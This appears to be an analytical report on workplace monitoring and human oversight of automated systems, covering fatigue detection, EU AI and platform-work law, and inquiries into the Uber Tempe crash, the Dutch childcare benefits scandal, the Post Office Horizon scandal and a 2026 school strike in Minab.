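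The way managers present monitoring may matter as much as the software. In a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelance marketplace Upwork, top performers became nearly 20% less productive when they were suddenly allowed to turn off the monitoring and given no reason. Their productivity didn't fall when they were told that this freedom was a reward for good work. This suggests that the monitoring had been useful but that a manager's trust could replace it, at least for people who were already doing well.

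### Detecting fatigue

Hardoon's example of fatigue monitoring comes from cars. Drowsiness systems look for indirect signs, such as erratic steering, drifting within the lane or, with a camera, drooping eyelids. Researchers test these systems against imperfect measures of tiredness, such as drivers' own ratings or brain activity. A system's error rate therefore depends on how its developers define drowsiness and on which drivers and roads they use in testing, and that rate won't carry over to people at desks.

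Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a call centre checks 100 operators once an hour during an eight-hour shift, and the operator is dangerously tired in 5% of the 800 checks. A detector that catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others will give 32 correct warnings and 76 false ones.

A drowsiness warning in a private car goes to the driver, who can ignore a false alarm or stop for a rest. If a call centre sends the warnings to a supervisor, an operator whose eyelids naturally droop could get a reputation for being tired. Signs of tiredness are also harder to interpret at a desk, because an operator who looks away from the screen may be thinking, and one who answers slowly may have a difficult caller.

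The danger is usually less immediate too. A driver who falls asleep can kill someone within seconds, whereas a call centre can often ring back and correct a bad answer. Intrusive monitoring is therefore easier to justify in a vehicle or a mine. According to Scientific American, an Australian mining company found that brainwave-tracking headbands cut fatigue-related accidents almost to zero. Many miners might well accept the headbands if they caused that drop, but the finding is the company's own, and other safety measures may have contributed.

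Simpler measures can backfire as well. A 2020 study found that truck drivers under electronic monitoring were less likely to exceed their daily driving limits but more likely to crash. They may have hurried to finish before their hours ran out. An employer that looked only at hours would have wrongly concluded that safety was improving.

Planted errors measure more directly whether fatigue affects the work of people who review AI outputs. An organisation could compare the team's catch rate in the first and second halves of a shift. With 100 planted errors a month, split evenly between the halves, it would need about three and a half months for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 45%. If it found a drop, it could shorten shifts or add breaks for everyone without filming anyone's face. This wouldn't identify a person who is dangerously tired today, so a hospital would still need staff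 to feel free to say when they are.

### Legal limits in the EU

The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025, although its duties on human oversight have been postponed. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

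An employer may therefore be able to detect fatigue but generally can't use AI to judge whether an operator sounds irritated. This distinction could be hard to enforce, because an employer might use the same camera to label someone "tired" or "bored". Some other close monitoring also falls outside the EU ban. Burger King, for example, is introducing a headset assistant that tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you". The ban probably wouldn't cover software that only recognises words.

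Data protection law adds broader limits. An employer needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for monitoring, and may collect only what that purpose requires. Employees' consent is rarely a sound basis, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. A fatigue score may also count as health data, which has stricter protection. These rules make it difficult for an employer to set pay using data it collected for safety. But an employer can state from the start that it is measuring performance, so the law doesn't guarantee the separation that pilots have negotiated.

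The Platform Work Directive is more specific, but it covers only digital labour platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. As Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* summarises the definition, a platform organises paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. Most hospitals, banks and call centres would fall outside this definition. Governments could extend the rules to other employers, but Germany doesn't currently plan to, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

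The EU's Platform Work Directive bars platforms from monitoring workers' private conversations, tracking them off duty or predicting whether they will join a union, as Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) explains. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and consult workers' representatives before making major changes. The directive also bans processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state, so a platform that used a camera to detect tired couriers would have to argue that tiredness is neither emotional nor psychological.

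Only four EU countries, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, met the deadline of 2 December 2026 for putting these rules into national law, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). In late November, eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to court, which may lead to fines, but workers could wait a long time for protection.

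Unions and platforms disagree about how far the national laws should go. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation argues that more and more workers face invasive management by algorithm, and that the delay denies millions of people basic rights. Bolt and Wolt, which run ride-hailing and delivery apps, welcomed Estonia's decision to do only what the directive requires. Wolt's head of public policy told dv.ee (*Платформы довольны*, 2026) that further requirements would have been an unjustified administrative burden.

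Bolt addresses fatigue without cameras, by reminding drivers and couriers who have worked for a long time to take a break. But a Bolt manager told ERR News (*How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?*, 2026) that in some cases the company can't force them off the platform. Counting hours is much less intrusive than scanning faces. However, a reminder won't help much if people can't afford to stop, and Bolt can't see any hours they work for a competitor. Kaire Holts, who studies platform work in Estonia, said that workers' representatives seemed to be absent from the discussions about the new platform work law.

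### When monitoring is worth having

Airlines and ordinary employers both record their staff in great detail, so how they use the data is more likely to explain the different results than how much they collect. Airlines look for faults in procedures and training, and someone the pilots trust controls access to pilots' names. Many other employers compare individuals against targets. No study has tested these features separately. Pilots' strong unions and shared interest in avoiding crashes probably help too.

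It therefore seems important that the measure tracks the outcome the organisation cares about, and that someone has the authority and money to change the work when the results are bad. Staff should help decide what the employer records and who can see it. They should also be able to report honest mistakes without punishment, though this protection shouldn't cover deliberate harm. Individual assessments should be separate from this monitoring, so that people know when their performance is being judged.

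In Hardoon's call centre, the employer could continuously record how many calls the AI transfers, how long callers wait and how often they ring back with the same problem. If errors rise after a surge in transfers, someone the operators have helped choose could ask those involved what went wrong and pass on the explanation without their names.

An employer can also test whether monitoring helps by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its teams. It should then compare error rates, stress and staff turnover between the two groups over several months, since an early improvement may fade. Before the test starts, managers should write down what they would change if the figures got worse. If they can only think of telling people to try harder, the monitoring will probably just add pressure.

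## What inquiries found after failures

Monitoring people does little good if nobody looks at the results. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. A camera recorded the driver throughout the trip, but Uber rarely reviewed such recordings.

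Investigators who can demand documents and question witnesses can find out what each person knew, how much time they had to act and whether they had the authority to do so. They can then compare these findings with records from the time and with who took the blame.

### Six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

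| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the label repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
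| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The safety driver was supposed to deal with real emergencies during that second, but the car did not signal when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. When the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

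The safety driver's job was to watch the road and the software, keep her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and log unusual events on a tablet. She had full authority to brake and a clear view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no activity.

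Her managers had months to intervene. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one, which left the driver with more to do and no one else to keep watch. It also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

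Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and its managers said they spot-checked the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation, so nobody can calculate how common violations were. Most checks followed a report about a particular driver, and nobody had reported this driver. Her file contained an award for good performance and no reprimands.

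The driver's clean file was weak evidence, because investigators found no sign that anyone had watched her recordings. A supervisor who checked ten random moments from her last trip would have had a 98% chance of seeing her looking down at least once. We don't know whether her earlier trips would have looked the same. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

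The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against their growing complacency. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The agency doesn't assign legal blame, so the order of these factors doesn't rank guilt.

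### The moral crumple zone

Only the safety driver faced criminal charges. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB published its criticisms of Uber, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The county attorney had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. Prosecutors later charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

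Elish (2019) names this kind of outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. American news coverage nevertheless focused on the pilots' mistakes.

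The Tempe case fits the idea only in part. Uber designed a job that people do badly, removed the colleague and the automatic braking that might have made up for a lapse, and escaped prosecution. The driver had no say in any of that, but she did have control of the car. The brake worked, she could see the road, and investigators concluded that she was watching her phone. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it was less clear whether the driver had been looking at her phone or the tablet. It seems fair to hold her responsible for not watching the road, though it may have been unjust that only she was prosecuted.

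Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mostly right after a highly publicised accident. In Tempe, the police chief suggested soon after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault, while the NTSB took 20 months to finish its investigation. Elish gives the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, as a counterexample. By the time the public heard about it, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer instead of the technicians.

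### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The person in Tempe had a real opportunity to intervene and failed to use it. Officials who reviewed childcare benefits in the Netherlands had much less opportunity to intervene. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay years of benefits. Families lost homes, jobs and savings.

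For part of that time, the authority used a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of containing errors, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators, and ruled this discriminatory.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the reviewing officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. They could ask the family for documents, but they couldn't tell whether the score was based on a suspicious payment or mostly on nationality. They therefore lacked a basic condition for effective oversight, knowledge of what might be wrong with the output.

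Better information alone would not have protected the families. The authority interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who received €10,000 and couldn't prove a small contribution of their own might have to repay all of it. An official could examine the file carefully, correctly find a minor error and still ruin the family. A log of these cases would record only that a person had reviewed each one. If a self-learning model is trained to treat such decisions as correct, each harsh decision also counts as confirmation that the model was right to flag the case.

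The model was only part of the cause. Many families came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childminding agency and treated all its clients as possible fraudsters. Switching off the model would have spared some families, but the authority would have kept its harsh rule and its attitude to parents.

Some people inside the authority understood the problem. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, wrote a memo saying that the authority had acted wrongly in one of these group investigations and should compensate the parents. She had the information and had taken the time to assess it, but the decision was up to managers, who didn't follow her advice.

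A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers and civil servants, but also parliament, which had passed the law, and the administrative courts, which had long upheld its harsh application. The government resigned in January 2021. By then, parents had been blamed for years, and the presumption that they were at fault had protected the system from scrutiny, though they weren't a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense because they didn't operate it.

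### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office scandal involved accounting software, not AI, but it is a clear case of an institution presuming that a machine was right and people were at fault. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches, had to use Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed more money than there was in the till, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible for the difference. It often demanded repayment, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself.

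City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted, 50 to 60 of them escaped conviction, and some 236 went to prison. The courts relied on Horizon's figures, so the conviction rate of around 94% was not independent evidence that those figures were correct.

Sub-postmasters knew that the figures didn't match their own records, but they couldn't inspect the software to find out why, as Fujitsu's engineers could. The Post Office had the authority to stop the prosecutions and many years in which to do it. Its chair, Nigel Railton, acknowledged in a statement from the Post Office (2025) that it "did not listen to postmasters".

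In 2019, sub-postmasters won a High Court case establishing that Horizon could cause unexplained losses. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer* reports that over 700 people have since had their convictions overturned. Parliament quashed most of these convictions together in 2024. This was much faster than separate appeals, but no court re-examined the individual cases.

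The public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon IT system, led by retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, heard from 298 witnesses and examined about 2.3 million pages of documents, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) summarises the first volume of the inquiry's final report, which covers the human impact and compensation. Williams found that Fujitsu employees knew Horizon had bugs and that Post Office officials should have known, yet both organisations kept up the false claim that Horizon's data were accurate.

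Witnesses and documents at the inquiry also indicated that the Post Office knew of bugs when it introduced Horizon, that prosecution witnesses changed their statements at its prompting, and that lawyers hid evidence that would have undermined the prosecutions. The first volume doesn't establish who was responsible for each of these acts. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the rest of the report would appear in September 2026 at the earliest, and that even this date was very unlikely. It added that the police, who were investigating more than 45 people by mid-2025, were waiting for the full report before recommending charges.

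Sub-postmasters fit the idea of a moral crumple zone better than the Tempe driver does. They had to use Horizon, which they could neither inspect nor correct, and its reputation survived as long as courts blamed them for the losses.

The law made this easier, because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Prosecutors had to prove that it was until 1999, when Parliament abolished the requirement as the Post Office was introducing Horizon. A defendant can still challenge the presumption, but the organisation that runs the computer usually holds the evidence of a fault. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform between January and April 2025, when the presumption was still in force.

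Restoring the old rule could be burdensome, because prosecutors might have to prove that a phone was working before they could use any text message. Marshall, Christie and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence*, proposed a more practical first step, which would require the party relying on a computer to disclose its known errors and how they are managed. This would have helped sub-postmasters a great deal if the Post Office had complied honestly. Employers could apply the same principle to AI by giving anyone who disputes an output the system's error history, instead of requiring them to prove a fault they can't see.

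### The school in Minab

Official findings are still not available for the most serious recent case, a 2026 strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

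Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The Next Web in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

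A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. That doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams may have worked at once and chosen targets well in advance. An investigation would have to find out who approved this target, how old their information was, and whether the warnings reached them in time. Until then, the statement that a human made the final decision is very little evidence of whether that person could have prevented the strike.

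### Judging with hindsight

Investigators know the outcome, which makes it harder for them to judge what people should have foreseen. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was because you know it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked one group to decide in advance whether a city should pay for a bridge operator to guard against a flood. About a quarter thought the precaution was worth its cost. A second group had the same information about the risk but also learned that the city had not hired an operator and a flood had followed. More than half of them judged the city negligent.

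Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote of the Tempe crash that the sequence of events was predictable except for its exact time and place. Records made before the crash are the best way to check such a claim, and they support it only in part. Uber trained its drivers to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and it had already caught 18 drivers using phones. But another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of Uber's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, and the test car had not hit a pedestrian in any of them. Uber had good reason to expect distracted drivers and jaywalkers, but it is less clear that its managers could have seen how likely a death was.

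Inquiries also can't measure how often oversight succeeds, because they start with a failure. Suppose safety drivers face 1,000 dangerous software errors and correct 990. The other ten lead to crashes, and investigators find each time that the driver didn't intervene. If drivers had faced only 20 errors and corrected ten, investigators would still have had ten crashes and the same findings, but the drivers would have corrected 50% of the errors instead of 99%.

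Landsberg's remark that driver error plays a part in more than 90% of road crashes has the same limitation, since it leaves out the crashes that drivers prevent. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before Herzberg's death. Its recordings of those trips could have shown how often safety drivers stepped in when they needed to, and how often they looked away and nothing went wrong.
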